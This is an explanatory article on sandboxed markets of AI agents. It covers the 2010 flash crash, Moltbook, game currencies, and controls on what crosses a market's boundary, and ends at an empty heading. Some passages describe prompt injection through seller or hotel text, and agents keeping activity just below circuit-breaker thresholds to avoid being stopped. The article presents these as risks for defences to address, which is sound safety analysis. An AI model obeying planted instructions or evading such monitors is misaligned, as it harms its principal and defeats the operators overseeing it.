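# Sandboxed economies of AI agents: building small, bounded markets to study agent behaviour before open deployment

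## What a sandboxed agent economy is and why people build them

A sandboxed agent economy is a market in which AI agents trade with one another while its operators control what passes between it and the human economy. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic set one up in its San Francisco office. It gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each, and copies of its Claude model negotiated on their behalf to buy and sell their belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human intervention, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

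An AI agent here is a system that uses an AI model to take actions such as searching, negotiating and paying, with little step-by-step human direction. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from ordinary software with the example of an economist looking for literature. A search engine retrieves papers, but the economist has to refine the query and interpret the results. An agent takes the request in plain language, searches, reads the results, decides what to look for next and delivers a report. An agent with a budget can shop in much the same way.

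A two-sided market is a platform where two groups, usually consumers and businesses, find each other and trade, as on Amazon or Facebook Marketplace. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "two-sided agentic market" for one where software agents represent both groups and deal directly with each other. The wider term "sandbox economy" comes from *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), where it means a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. The paper classifies these economies by origin (whether someone built them deliberately) and permeability (how far events inside can affect the outside, and vice versa).

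Programmers and regulators already used the word "sandbox" for other things. A software sandbox confines one program. The operating system or browser restricts the program's access to files, memory and the network so that, if it is faulty or malicious, it cannot damage the rest of the machine. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which an authority lets a firm try a new product within agreed limits, often with real customers. A sandbox economy is a whole market with a boundary around it. One project can involve all three, but they guard against different failures. An agent securely confined to its own software sandbox can still overpay, collude with a rival or join a mass sell-off, because it does these things through messages and orders it is allowed to send.

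### Why testing one agent at a time is not enough

How well an agent does in a market depends on what the other participants do, and their behaviour depends partly on the agent. For example, a program that fills in job applications helps the first person who uses it, but if every job seeker has one, employers get more applications than they can handle and no applicant is better placed than before. Shahidi and colleagues cite a similar case, in which applying has become so much easier that many firms report several times more applications than in earlier years. Using the tool is sensible for each applicant, and a test on one applicant would show that it helps, but the test would miss the congestion that arises when many applicants use it.

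Most research up to 2025 could not have detected such effects. Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier studies mostly tested agents alone or in structured two-party exchanges, such as a negotiation over one item. In a working market, agents also choose whom to deal with, rivals make competing offers, and each side has private information. The customer's agent does not know which business can fill the order or at what price, and the business's agent does not know the customer's budget.

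### The flash crash of 2010

The standard example of automated traders producing an outcome nobody intended is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, with no fresh news to explain it. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the sequence in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch published an edited version of their summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The trouble centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and was then worth about $50,000.

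Worry about European government debt had already pushed the market down that day, and standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The whole sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using a combination of manual trading and programs that took price and time into account.

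The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and rarely hold large positions. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold roughly 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, almost all of it buying and quickly reselling. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

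A simplified calculation shows how such a loop can grow on its own. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to $N$ trades within the minute, counting the original sale, as other traders pass it along. The program's sales in the next minute are at least $0.09 \times N$ times its sales in the current minute. Once $N$ passes about 11, sales grow each minute even if no new investor wants to buy.

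The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between linked markets, bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Buyers then ran out, and the price fell another 1.7% between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27. In those 14 seconds, high-frequency traders bought and resold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. At 2:45:28 a circuit breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which automatically halts trading when a risk measure passes a threshold, stopped the E-mini for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to climb, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

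The worst price swings in individual shares came after that pause. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, and many of those systems stopped at the same time. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) quotes an account in which shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and back to $39.51 by 2:50. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal.

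A careful reviewer might have caught the fund's selling rule in advance, because a program that sells regardless of price is clearly hazardous. The other programs would have been harder to catch. A rule that stops trading when prices swing wildly looks prudent in any one firm, but it did damage because many firms had one. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used account-level records of every E-mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before. It found that the statistical relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and price movements was the same during the crash as on the earlier days, although it did change for the slower market makers. Studying the high-frequency traders' programs earlier that week would therefore have given an inspector no warning of the crash.

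The same kinds of traders met in the same market from 3 to 5 May 2010 without a crash, so putting agents together is not enough to reveal a rare failure. Somebody has to run the market many times, and under strain, before one is likely to show up, and simulation makes this possible. The model in *Rock around the Clock* (2014) simulates an exchange with slow and fast traders, and flash crashes appear only when the fast traders are present. Because the traders follow rules that the modellers wrote, the result shows that fast trading can produce such crashes, but not what caused the one in 2010.

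Experts still disagree about what caused the crash. US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to give a false picture of supply or demand. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a settlement in which Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders on the day of the crash. Orders from one of Sarao's programs made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book before they were cancelled at 2:40, just before the steepest fall. Aldrich and colleagues analysed the order book at millisecond resolution and think it "highly unlikely" that these orders caused the crash, because they were far from the market price and orders at that depth had little or no measurable effect on later prices. Their analysis supports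 the regulators' account of a badly executed sale in an already unsettled market, though they acknowledge that they cannot rule out that some programs reacted to Sarao's orders.

One problem with that account is that the size of the sale doesn't explain the size of the fall. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) uses a general formula for how far a large order moves prices, which gives a fall of 0.61% for this sale. The actual fall was 5.12%. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the speed of the selling magnified its effect. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, an INSEAD Knowledge article summarising joint work with Albert Menkveld, Bart Yueshen emphasises a breakdown of arbitrage between trading venues just before the crash. The fund sold most of its contracts after the breakdown, at terrible prices, so on this reading it was a victim. Yueshen also says that the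 true cause remains unknown.

This dispute does not weaken the argument for testing whole markets, because none of these accounts attributes the entire fall to one program acting alone. If anything, it strengthens the argument. Aldrich and colleagues note that nobody can replicate the circumstances of the crash and that analysts lack the specifications of the algorithms active that day. The builder of a sandbox, by contrast, knows which agents took part, can keep every message, and can rerun the market with one trader removed.

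### What else a sandbox is for

The same control lets a builder compare market rules, such as whether a platform shows a shopping agent three offers or a hundred, or whether it makes sellers wait before they reply. Such rules are hard to compare in a live market, where prices, customers and competitors change at the same time as the rule. In a sandbox, the builder can change only the rule and keep the agents and their tasks fixed. Bansal and colleagues designed their simulated marketplace partly for such comparisons, and made it possible to add features like refunds and reviews later without breaking earlier experiments.

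Researchers can also use a sandbox to test attacks on agents. In an attack known as prompt injection, a seller's text contains instructions planted to make an agent that reads it do something its principal never wanted. Testing this on real shoppers would mean cheating them, but the businesses and money in a sandbox are invented, so researchers can safely find out which attacks work on which models.

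Sandboxed economies also let researchers measure how much principals gain from their agents' trades. A completed purchase is weak evidence that an agent served its principal well, since the agent may have missed a better one. The usual measure is utility, the value a principal gets from a trade minus the price paid. Researchers can't observe that value directly in a live market, but in a simulation the builder assigns it. If a customer values a meal at $20 and the agent pays $12, the utility is $8; if another restaurant would have served the same meal for $9, the agent could have saved the customer $3 more. However, invented preferences are tidier than real ones. In markets like Anthropic's, which use real people's belongings, the preferences are real but utility is harder to measure precisely.

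Another purpose is containment, which applies to agent economies meant to last as well as to experiments. Tomašev and colleagues want enough insulation to keep instability among agents from spreading quickly into the human economy. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so human supervisors will often be too slow to intervene, and safeguards have to be in place beforehand. They cite the 2010 flash crash as a warning. They say automated trading triggered it, with more confidence than the evidence allows, but whatever the trigger, the fall did spread from futures to shares within minutes. They also accept that a fully sealed agent economy would be useless. A research simulation can stay closed, but an economy meant to book hotels or buy computing time has to interact with the outside economy.

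### An early bounded market, and why the question returned

Computer scientists built small markets for software traders a quarter of a century ago. In February 2000 the University of Michigan's *Lab sponsors competition for e-commerce robots* (2000) announced a contest for programs that would bargain with one another in automated auctions, and the first Trading Agent Competition took place in Boston that July. Each program played a travel agent, bidding in many auctions at once to assemble trips for a group of imaginary clients. A flight was worth little without a hotel room for the same nights, so bidding well in one auction didn't guarantee a good result. By the second year Wellman, Greenwald and colleagues, in *The 2001 Trading Agent Competition*, saw substantial progress among the entrants. After three years Wellman, Cheng and colleagues, in *Trading agents competing*, assessed the field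 almost entirely by profits and who ended up with what, rather than by how each program worked. That approach also suits today's agents, because their reasoning is hard to inspect. But research teams wrote the competition's entrants for one game with fixed rules. An agent built on a language model can enter a market nobody designed it for and negotiate in ordinary sentences, which leaves far more room for persuasion, confusion and fraud.

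In 2025 such agents began to appear on both sides of commercial markets. Bansal and colleagues list OpenAI's Operator, which browsed websites for shoppers, and Amazon's Rufus and Expedia's Romie, which answered customers' questions for businesses. Each was still designed to deal with a human on the other side. Letting agents talk to each other is attractive because a business rarely lists every configuration it could sell, and a person won't call twenty firms to ask, but an agent can ask them all with almost no effort. Companies were already preparing for this. Google published a protocol for communication between agents and, with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal, another for payments that agents initiate.

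Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, warned in September 2025 that the current course would lead by accident to a vast agent economy with few barriers between it and the human one. Microsoft researchers released the Magentic Marketplace simulation the following month, and Anthropic ran its office market in December. When Anthropic published the results in April 2026, it expected more trade between agents before long and noted that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf did not yet exist.

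## Origin and permeability, the two choices that define a sandbox

Tomašev and colleagues warned of an accidental agent economy with few barriers around it, predicting both its origin and its permeability. They call an agent economy intentional if somebody builds it for a purpose, and emergent if it grows out of many separate decisions to adopt agents. Origin and permeability vary independently, since people can build an open market on purpose and a closed one could in principle arise by accident.

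That gives four combinations, and three of them have a real example.

| | Sealed, or nearly so | Open to the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace simulation, with invented customers, businesses and money | Anthropic's office market, where agents traded employees' real belongings |
| **Emergent** | No clear case | The token economy on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents |

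Tomašev and colleagues observe that early proposals were for AI sandboxes that were intentional and permeable. They expect the right degree of permeability to differ by industry. Agents for high-risk sectors might have to pass tests in a sealed sandbox first, while agents for low-risk sectors might not.

### Looking for an emergent, sealed economy

Moltbook, a discussion site much like Reddit but intended for AI agents, opened in January 2026. It seems at first to belong in the empty cell, because nobody assembled its agents for an economic purpose and they dealt with one another on a site of their own. An economy of sorts grew there. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts from the first 61 days and found that 62.8% were token operations, mostly claims to newly created digital tokens.

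To get tokens, an agent posted a short line of code naming a token and an amount. A program on another website read the post and credited the agent's account. The agent could then link the account to a wallet on Base, a public blockchain, and claim the tokens there as ordinary crypto-assets. Outside developers had adapted the scheme from one used on Bitcoin, and it spread as people set up their agents to take part. Moltbook's operators did not design the scheme, so the economy was emergent, although the site itself was designed. But the economy was not sealed, because once tokens were on Base, their owner could send them to anyone with a wallet.

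People crossed the boundary too. Moltbook did not check whether an account belonged to an agent, and Ayan could not tell which agents acted on their own and which had a person directing them. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that some people appeared to be posing as AI. According to 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*, a misconfigured database also made it possible for outsiders to post as any agent on the site. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to separate autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones, and traced the site's much-discussed talk of AI consciousness to accounts with clear signs of human involvement.

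Information could also leave Moltbook. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the site's agents as having jobs elsewhere as personal assistants or coding tools. An agent that remembered what it read on Moltbook could carry that information, including any instructions an attacker had planted, into its other work.

Moltbook is a weak example of an economy because nearly all the token activity was minting, where an agent claims new tokens by posting a request, without a seller or negotiation. If a market requires agents to trade with one another, most of the agents posting about tokens were not taking part in one.

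So the cell stays empty, as we would expect. Agents cost money to run, and people pay for them because they want something in the outside world, such as a hotel booking or a token that might be worth dollars. An economy that grows out of such deployments will therefore be connected to the outside world from the start. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that some impermeability could arise naturally, for example if people and AI agents found it difficult to do business with each other. That might reduce exchange across the boundary, but it is unlikely to stop it.

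### Permeability by channel and direction

A market can be open in one respect and closed in another, so its permeability is best described separately for money, goods, information and people, and for each direction. In Anthropic's office market, the employees' budgets brought in at most $6,900. Goods crossed completely, since the snowboard started with one employee and ended up with another. The human participants were all Anthropic employees, and information about the trades reached the public when the company published its results. The label "permeable" fits this market, but it would fit equally well if the market let in unlimited money from strangers.

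A simple ratio makes the two directions explicit. It is only an illustration, and nobody uses it as a standard measure. For any one channel, let

$$p_{\text{out}} = \frac{\text{resulting change outside}}{\text{initial change inside}}, \qquad p_{\text{in}} = \frac{\text{resulting change inside}}{\text{initial change outside}}.$$

The two ratios describe different events, so one does not determine the other. A national recession hurts the shops in a small town, but the closure of those shops barely affects the national economy. For the town, $p_{\text{in}}$ is high and $p_{\text{out}}$ is close to zero.

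Now suppose agents trade imaginary hotel rooms for play dollars in a market that is sealed for money and goods but open to information. Nobody can exchange a play dollar for a real one or sleep in a room bought inside, so both ratios are zero for money and for goods. But the agents can look up real hotel prices, and real hotels can see the sandbox prices. If the agents pay 8 play dollars more when real room prices rise by $10, and real hotels charge $2 more when sandbox room prices rise by 10 play dollars, then $p_{\text{in}} = 0.8$ and $p_{\text{out}} = 0.2$ for information.

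Suppose a fault among the agents knocks 100 play dollars off the sandbox price. Real hotels cut their rates by $20. The agents see the cut and take another 16 play dollars off, the hotels respond with another $3.20, and so on. Each round is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ times the size of the one before, so the total fall in real rates is

$$\frac{\$20}{1 - 0.16} \approx \$23.81.$$

Real hotels lose almost $24 a room even though no money has crossed the boundary. If the product of the two ratios reached 1, the rounds would stop shrinking, as the fund's sales did in the simplified flash-crash calculation once each sale led to enough trades. Blocking price information in either direction breaks the loop. If the agents can't see real prices, the loss stops at $20 a room, and if the hotels can't see sandbox prices, they lose nothing.

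The ratios have limits. A figure estimated on a calm day may be far too low in a panic, when everybody is watching the same price. Some leaks, such as a customer's medical details or a planted instruction, have no natural unit. The ratios also don't measure scale, and a $p_{\text{out}}$ that is harmless in a market worth a few thousand dollars is dangerous in one worth billions. Tomašev and colleagues similarly say that the insulation a sandbox can offer depends on the share of all economic activity that passes through it.

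### What online games show about holding a boundary

Operators of online games faced this problem long before it arose with AI agents. They wanted players to trade inside the game, but many also wanted to keep real money out.

In *Virtual Worlds*, Castronova (2001) studied the economy of EverQuest, a fantasy game that a Sony company launched in March 1999. Players earned its currency, platinum pieces, by killing monsters and selling what they found. Sony claimed the game's items as its intellectual property and had pressed eBay and Yahoo to shut down auctions of them. Players kept trading, and Castronova's impression was that the ban had little effect.

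The trade was hard to stop because the sale and payment took place outside the game, where Sony had no control. The buyer and seller agreed on a price at an auction site, and the buyer paid in dollars. Their characters then met in the game, and one handed over the platinum. The platinum never left Sony's servers, and the handover looked the same as a gift between friends. To prevent it, Sony would have had to stop players from giving things to each other, which was part of the game.

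On an ordinary Thursday in September 2001, one website completed 112 auctions of game goods for about $9,200 and 32 auctions of currency for another $3,700. At that pace, the site would handle about $4.7 million a year, or 3.5% of Castronova's estimate of everything the game world produced. Across 616 currency auctions between May and September, a platinum piece sold for just over one US cent.

Players' time also crossed the boundary, and a ban on dollar sales did not prevent that. Castronova surveyed more than 3,600 players and found that 31.5% of the adults spent more hours a week in the game than at paid work. In the same survey, 39% of respondents said they would give up their job or studies if they could earn enough by selling things from the game. The respondents were volunteers recruited through fan sites, so they were probably keener than most players, although Castronova reweighted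 the answers to match the spread of characters in the game.

Selling game goods grew into an industry. Scientific American's *Gaming for Profits* estimates that more than 400,000 "gold farmers" in Asia spend their days collecting game currency for sale, and that the worldwide trade is worth at least $1 billion a year. Engadget's *World Bank report finds selling virtual goods in games more profitable* reports that paid gaming services had revenues of about $3 billion in 2009 but were the main source of income for only about 100,000 people. The figures are too rough to reconcile, but both imply a leak far larger than the one Castronova measured.

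By 2012 there were enough such currencies for the European Central Bank (ECB) to classify them. The ECB's *Virtual Currency Schemes* (2012) considers two channels, the exchange of currency and the purchase of real goods, and divides the currencies into three types:

- Closed currencies have almost no link to the real economy. Players of World of Warcraft, another fantasy game, earn its gold by playing and may spend it only in the game.
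- One-way currencies can be bought with ordinary money but not sold back. Facebook Credits cost 10 US cents each, and Facebook's terms did not allow for turning them back into dollars.
- Two-way currencies can be bought and sold. Users of Second Life, a virtual world, could buy its Linden Dollars with US dollars and sell their spare ones at market rates.

The ECB's own examples do not always fit its categories. World of Warcraft's publisher forbade sales of gold for real money and could ban players who broke the rule, but the ECB noted that a black market seemed to exist anyway. The ECB describes two-way currencies as ones that can buy real goods, but Linden Dollars, one of its two main case studies, could be exchanged for real money yet could buy only virtual goods and services inside Second Life.

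The ECB concluded that these currencies could not endanger financial stability because they had little connection with the real economy, people traded them in low volumes, and few people accepted them. Three years later, the ECB's *Virtual currency schemes* (2015) named the same three factors and judged them all still low. Only the first factor concerns permeability, while the other two concern size, so an operator who cannot fully close a boundary can still limit the damage by keeping the market small.

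China took a more selective approach in June 2009, when its culture and commerce ministries banned people from buying real goods and services with game money in order to limit its effect on the financial system, according to China Daily's *China bars use of virtual money for real goods trading* (2009). The most popular currency, the QQ coin, was issued by the internet company Tencent, which had at least 220 million registered users. Media reports put the trade in virtual money at several billion yuan a year, growing by about 20% annually. Cui Ran, an industry expert, thought the trade was still too small to shake the financial system but expected it to have an effect if it kept expanding.

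Koster (2009), a game designer, read the rule as a defence of the real currency, since many people in China trusted QQ coins enough to keep savings in them. The rule left alone players who spent real money on game money from gold farmers. The details in *汉坤专递* (2009), a newsletter from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, support that reading. Players could still buy game money with cash and trade it on licensed platforms. These platforms had to register sellers under their real names, tie each seller's account to a bank account in the same name, and keep records for at least 180 days. No company could both issue a currency and run an exchange for it.

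The ministries also addressed the gift problem that Sony had failed to solve. If an operator did not support trading in its currency, it had to disable transfers between users' accounts. But the official definition of game money excluded items that players won during play, which the ministries left for a later rule. Han Kun's summary therefore describes a fairly tight boundary around game money and a loose one around goods that people could sell for money.

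It is hard to know how well these limits held. The Ministry of Culture strengthened them in August 2010, according to a legal note on Mondaq. Niko Partners' *New MOC Rule for Virtual Currencies* describes another rule, due to take effect in May 2017, that more emphatically repeated the ban on exchanging game money for real money. Since regulators kept repeating the ban, it was probably not fully obeyed, although regulators also restate old rules when they revise the law for other reasons.

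China's approach looks more promising than Sony's for someone building an agent economy. Sony banned a popular trade outright and could no longer observe it, while China closed the channel that worried it most and kept much of the rest on platforms that had to know their sellers. The EverQuest trades also suggest that a builder needs to know what else the agents can reach, as well as what is in the sandbox's own records, because an agent with an account in the sandbox and a payment tool outside it could carry out both halves of such a trade by itself.

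### Are the two extremes useful?

Tomašev and colleagues call a fully sealed economy useless in their discussion of currencies for AI agents. The claim is correct for such currencies, because they would have to connect with existing markets and financial regulation.

Research, however, does not require a permeable sandbox. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes simulated economies in which a government could try out a tax reform, or study how investors and banks behave under limits on borrowing, before changing any real policy. Nothing traded in such a simulation has to leave it. EverQuest, on a larger scale, also produced two findings that did not depend on players selling game goods for dollars. The game ran on about 40 separate servers, each with its own copy of the world and its own population, and Castronova treated them as repeated trials. On 27 of the 40, players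 had settled on the same tunnel as their main marketplace, and on the others they had chosen one of two different places. Markets were poorly developed on the few servers where players could freely rob and kill each other.

Tomašev and colleagues accept this elsewhere in the paper, where they give safe experimentation as a reason to build an impermeable economy. Their claim still holds because they define permeability broadly, as any influence across the boundary. If a regulator changes a rule because of a simulation, something inside has affected the outside. A simulation that let nothing out, even to the people who built it, would be useless. A research sandbox therefore needs a flow of information across its boundary, but not flows of money or goods. That flow is fairly safe when results leave slowly and people check them on the way. If the hotels in the earlier example had read a report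 on the sandbox a year later, instead of following its prices by the minute, a fault among the agents would not have moved their rates.

At the other extreme, Tomašev and colleagues say that an emergent, fully permeable sandbox is in practice the same as AI agents taking part in the human economy. They still call it a "sandbox" so that they can compare this default with economies that somebody has deliberately bounded. That is reasonable in a framework, which needs a name for the whole range, but the word is misleading as a description. In software and in regulation, a sandbox is something that somebody sets up and can tighten. People who hear that the world is heading for a vast sandbox economy may well assume that it has boundaries, when Tomašev and colleagues are warning that nobody has built any.

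The paper's other term, "virtual agent economy", suits the open case better. "Sandbox" fits an economy with an identifiable operator and a channel that the operator can narrow. It fit EverQuest despite the game's leaks, because Sony ran the servers and set the rules for everyone on them. It would not fit agents from thousands of firms shopping on ordinary websites, since no single company or government could set the rules for all of them.

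## Controlling what crosses the boundary

An operator can limit permeability only channel by channel. A gated channel is one that the operator explicitly defines, monitors and limits, such as a payment route with a weekly maximum. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) recommend gates on every input and output of an agent market. Their main worry is that a group of agents might together become far more capable than any one of them, and they want barriers in place before that happens. They acknowledge that a sealed market would be safer but less realistic.

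The basic difficulty is called the leakage problem. An agent market is valuable because it can affect the outside world, but every channel it uses to do so can also carry harm. An agent that can email a hotel to book a room can also email the guest's passport number to a stranger. Closing the email channel stops both. A gate tries to let the booking through and block the passport number, but no single gate does this for every kind of harm.

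### Vetted data gateways

Agents get outside information through a data gateway. An agent can request data, such as a list of hotel prices, from an approved service through an API (a fixed interface that programs use to exchange data). It can't browse the web, so it can't open an arbitrary page where a stranger may have planted instructions.

Approved sources can also contain text planted to manipulate agents. Hotels, for example, write their own descriptions. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to clean incoming text and monitor what agents do after reading it. They also cite CaMeL, a stricter system designed on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. In CaMeL, a program separate from the agent controls where data may go and blocks forbidden transfers, even if an attacker has persuaded the agent to attempt them.

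Requests also carry information out of the sandbox. An agent that asks for the price of 40 rooms in Lisbon in the second week of May tells the hotel service something about its principal's plans. The gateway can remove the principal's name, but it still has to pass on the request.

Somebody also has to work out what each approved service does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had an AI model use developers' descriptions to sort software tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. On 100 held-out tools, the model agreed with human annotators about the main action 90% of the time and about the full set of actions 69% of the time. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so typical ones may be easier to classify. But the annotators read the same descriptions and never ran the tools, so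 a dishonest description could have misled both them and the model.

### An agent currency with limited exchange

An agent currency is money that an operator issues for use inside the sandbox. The strictest designs forbid exchanging it for ordinary money, and milder ones allow exchange up to a low limit. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest using such a currency to partly separate fast trading among agents from the rest of the economy, perhaps with people overseeing the exchange. They draw partly on community currencies, which towns or associations issue to encourage trade among their members.

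An example with invented numbers shows what a limit achieves. A market has 200 agents, each holding 1,000 credits. The operator redeems credits at $0.05 each, and caps redemptions at 2% of the total a week. The total exposure is

$$200 \times 1{,}000 \times \$0.05 = \$10{,}000,$$

and the largest weekly outflow is

$$0.02 \times \$10{,}000 = \$200.$$

A thief who took every credit on the first day could cash out only about $800 in four weeks, which gives the operator time to notice. Emptying the market would take 50 weeks. If the operator recalculated the 2% each week on the remaining credits, about 36% of the money would still be there after 50 weeks. These figures assume that the operator issues no more credits and keeps the redemption price fixed.

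The same delay hurts honest participants. If they lose confidence in the credits and all try to redeem them at once, the last in the queue will wait almost a year. Some would rather sell their credits to an outsider at a discount, which the cap doesn't prevent.

Real virtual economies have had this problem. Linden Lab's *New Adjustments to Monthly Process Credit Limits* describes how the company behind Second Life capped trading on its currency exchange and then limited monthly cash-outs, to prevent fraud and comply with regulations. But limits can send people to outside sellers. Lorna Sicling (2007) wrote in *Linden Dollar Traders on the Internet* that monthly trading limits on new accounts had led her to look for such sellers, and she shortlisted three. That is only one user's experience, but the European Central Bank thought there might be a black market in air miles, which airlines do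 not let customers turn back into money.

The games company Valve pays sellers on its official market in store credit. According to Engadget's *NY AG*, players can also sell their items for cash on third-party marketplaces, and New York's attorney general alleges that Valve assists those marketplaces. If that is true, Valve helped players get around its own limit on exchanging items for cash.

An operator could also set a different limit for each agent. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes auditing how well each agent withstands attacks and difficult conditions, and using its weakest result to determine how much money it may put at risk. An agent that negotiates well but is easy to trick would get a small budget. Baxi proves that this bounds the agents' total financial liability within the model. In practice, the bound depends on the quality of the audits and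 covers only the liabilities that somebody has counted.

### What the cap leaves unbounded

The $10,000 in the example limits what the operator can lose by redeeming credits, but not what a principal can lose through leaked information. If an agent reveals that its principal would pay $430,000 for a house on offer at $400,000, the principal could lose $30,000, three times the value of all the credits in the market, even if no credits change hands.

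Losses from contracts made outside the market have no limit either. A buyer's agent might pay a supplier's agent 10 credits, worth 50 cents, for a product demonstration and then recommend the supplier. If the supplier's agent lied about the product and the buyer signs a $50,000 contract because of that recommendation, the buyer could lose the full amount, which is five times the market's total exposure.

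Outsiders can also bet on what happens inside the sandbox. *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?* reports that traders on Polymarket, a betting site, put the chance that an agent from Moltbook would sue a human by 28 February at about 45%. Bets like this give people a reason to interfere with the sandbox. If outsiders had staked $100,000 on whether the sandbox price of computing time would pass 50 credits on Friday, a bettor might spend 4,000 credits, worth $200, to push the price past 50. The operator might never learn of the bet. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, describes permeability as a collective property that no single actor controls, and side bets are a clear example.

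### Legal owners and distinct persons

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent an unforgeable cryptographic key. A central directory would link each key to the agent's legal owner, and an agent created by another agent would be linked to the same owner. This rule keeps out anonymous agents and makes it harder for a banned owner to return with a new agent. It does not stop a properly registered agent from making a mistake or obeying planted instructions, and anyone who steals a key can act in the owner's name.

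Operators can attach more information to an identity with verifiable credentials, which *Virtual Agent Economies* describes as digitally signed certificates. A marketplace might certify that a seller has completed 500 sales, and a buyer's agent could check the signature without contacting the marketplace. The buyer still has to trust the marketplace, and a good record doesn't rule out fraud on the next sale.

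Identity checks can expose more information than a trade requires. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. A buyer's agent could prove that it can afford a $300 room without revealing that its budget is $900. Fresh proofs for each deal would also make an agent's trades hard to link. That protects principals, but it could also hide agents trading in circles to fake demand, because investigators would look for them by linking trades.

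The payment protocol in *AESP* (2026) makes a similar trade-off. It uses a new address for each transaction so that observers can't link an agent's payments by address alone, but they can link them once the owner gathers the money into one account.

A legal identity establishes who is responsible for an agent, but one person may own many agents. This matters if the operator gives something to each participant, because one person could use fake accounts to claim it many times, which is called a Sybil attack. In the example, 1,000 free credits are worth $50, so a person with 100 fake accounts could claim $5,000, half of the total.

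Proof of personhood is meant to stop one person from claiming many grants by showing that each account belongs to a distinct human being, without necessarily revealing which one. Tomašev and colleagues give two examples. BrightID relies on a person's connections to people it has already verified, and Worldcoin scans the iris and turns the scan into a unique code. Both could limit each person to one grant, but they can't detect whether that person is acting freely. Someone could pay 99 people $10 each to claim their grants and hand over the credits, and still make almost $4,000. Proof of personhood also doesn't show how an agent will behave, and it works better for giving grants to people than for controlling access by companies, which may have good reasons to run many agents.

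### Tamper-evident logs and circuit breakers

A tamper-evident log makes later changes to the record detectable. Each entry gets a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = H(\text{entry}_i, h_{i-1}).$$

If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest fingerprint can see that the record has changed. But if only the operator has a copy, they can rewrite the whole chain without anyone noticing.

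The log helps investigators after the event but does not admit or block anything. It may also deter owners who know that investigators can trace an action to them. It cannot show that an entry was false when it was recorded, or capture a deal that two agents made elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues want logs to include the agents' instructions and tool use as well as their outputs, because a payment record alone won't explain why an agent paid. Such a log would hold a lot of private information and would need protection.

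Circuit breakers limit activity while a problem is happening. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests triggers such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources. The first response might be to slow a few very active agents or raise their fees. A more serious alarm would pause all non-essential activity until someone found the cause.

These measures suit fast, visible problems. An agent that leaks one password a day would never trigger a limit on transaction volume. A pause in one market also may not protect the markets linked to it. In the 2010 flash crash, the worst swings in individual shares came after the futures exchange had paused trading. A pause can also harm an agent's principal, for example by stopping the agent after it has paid for a flight but before it has booked the hotel. Tomašev and colleagues therefore ask for a safe way to resume,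 and for a record of tasks that agents have passed to others, since stopping one agent may leave the agents it delegated to running.

Agents may also learn to stay just below a known threshold. If the breaker trips at 100 messages a minute, an agent can send 99. The proposed answer is to keep some thresholds secret and change them. But honest owners then can't tell which behaviour will get their agents stopped, and a patient attacker can still look for the limit by trial and error.

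### Human approval at high volume

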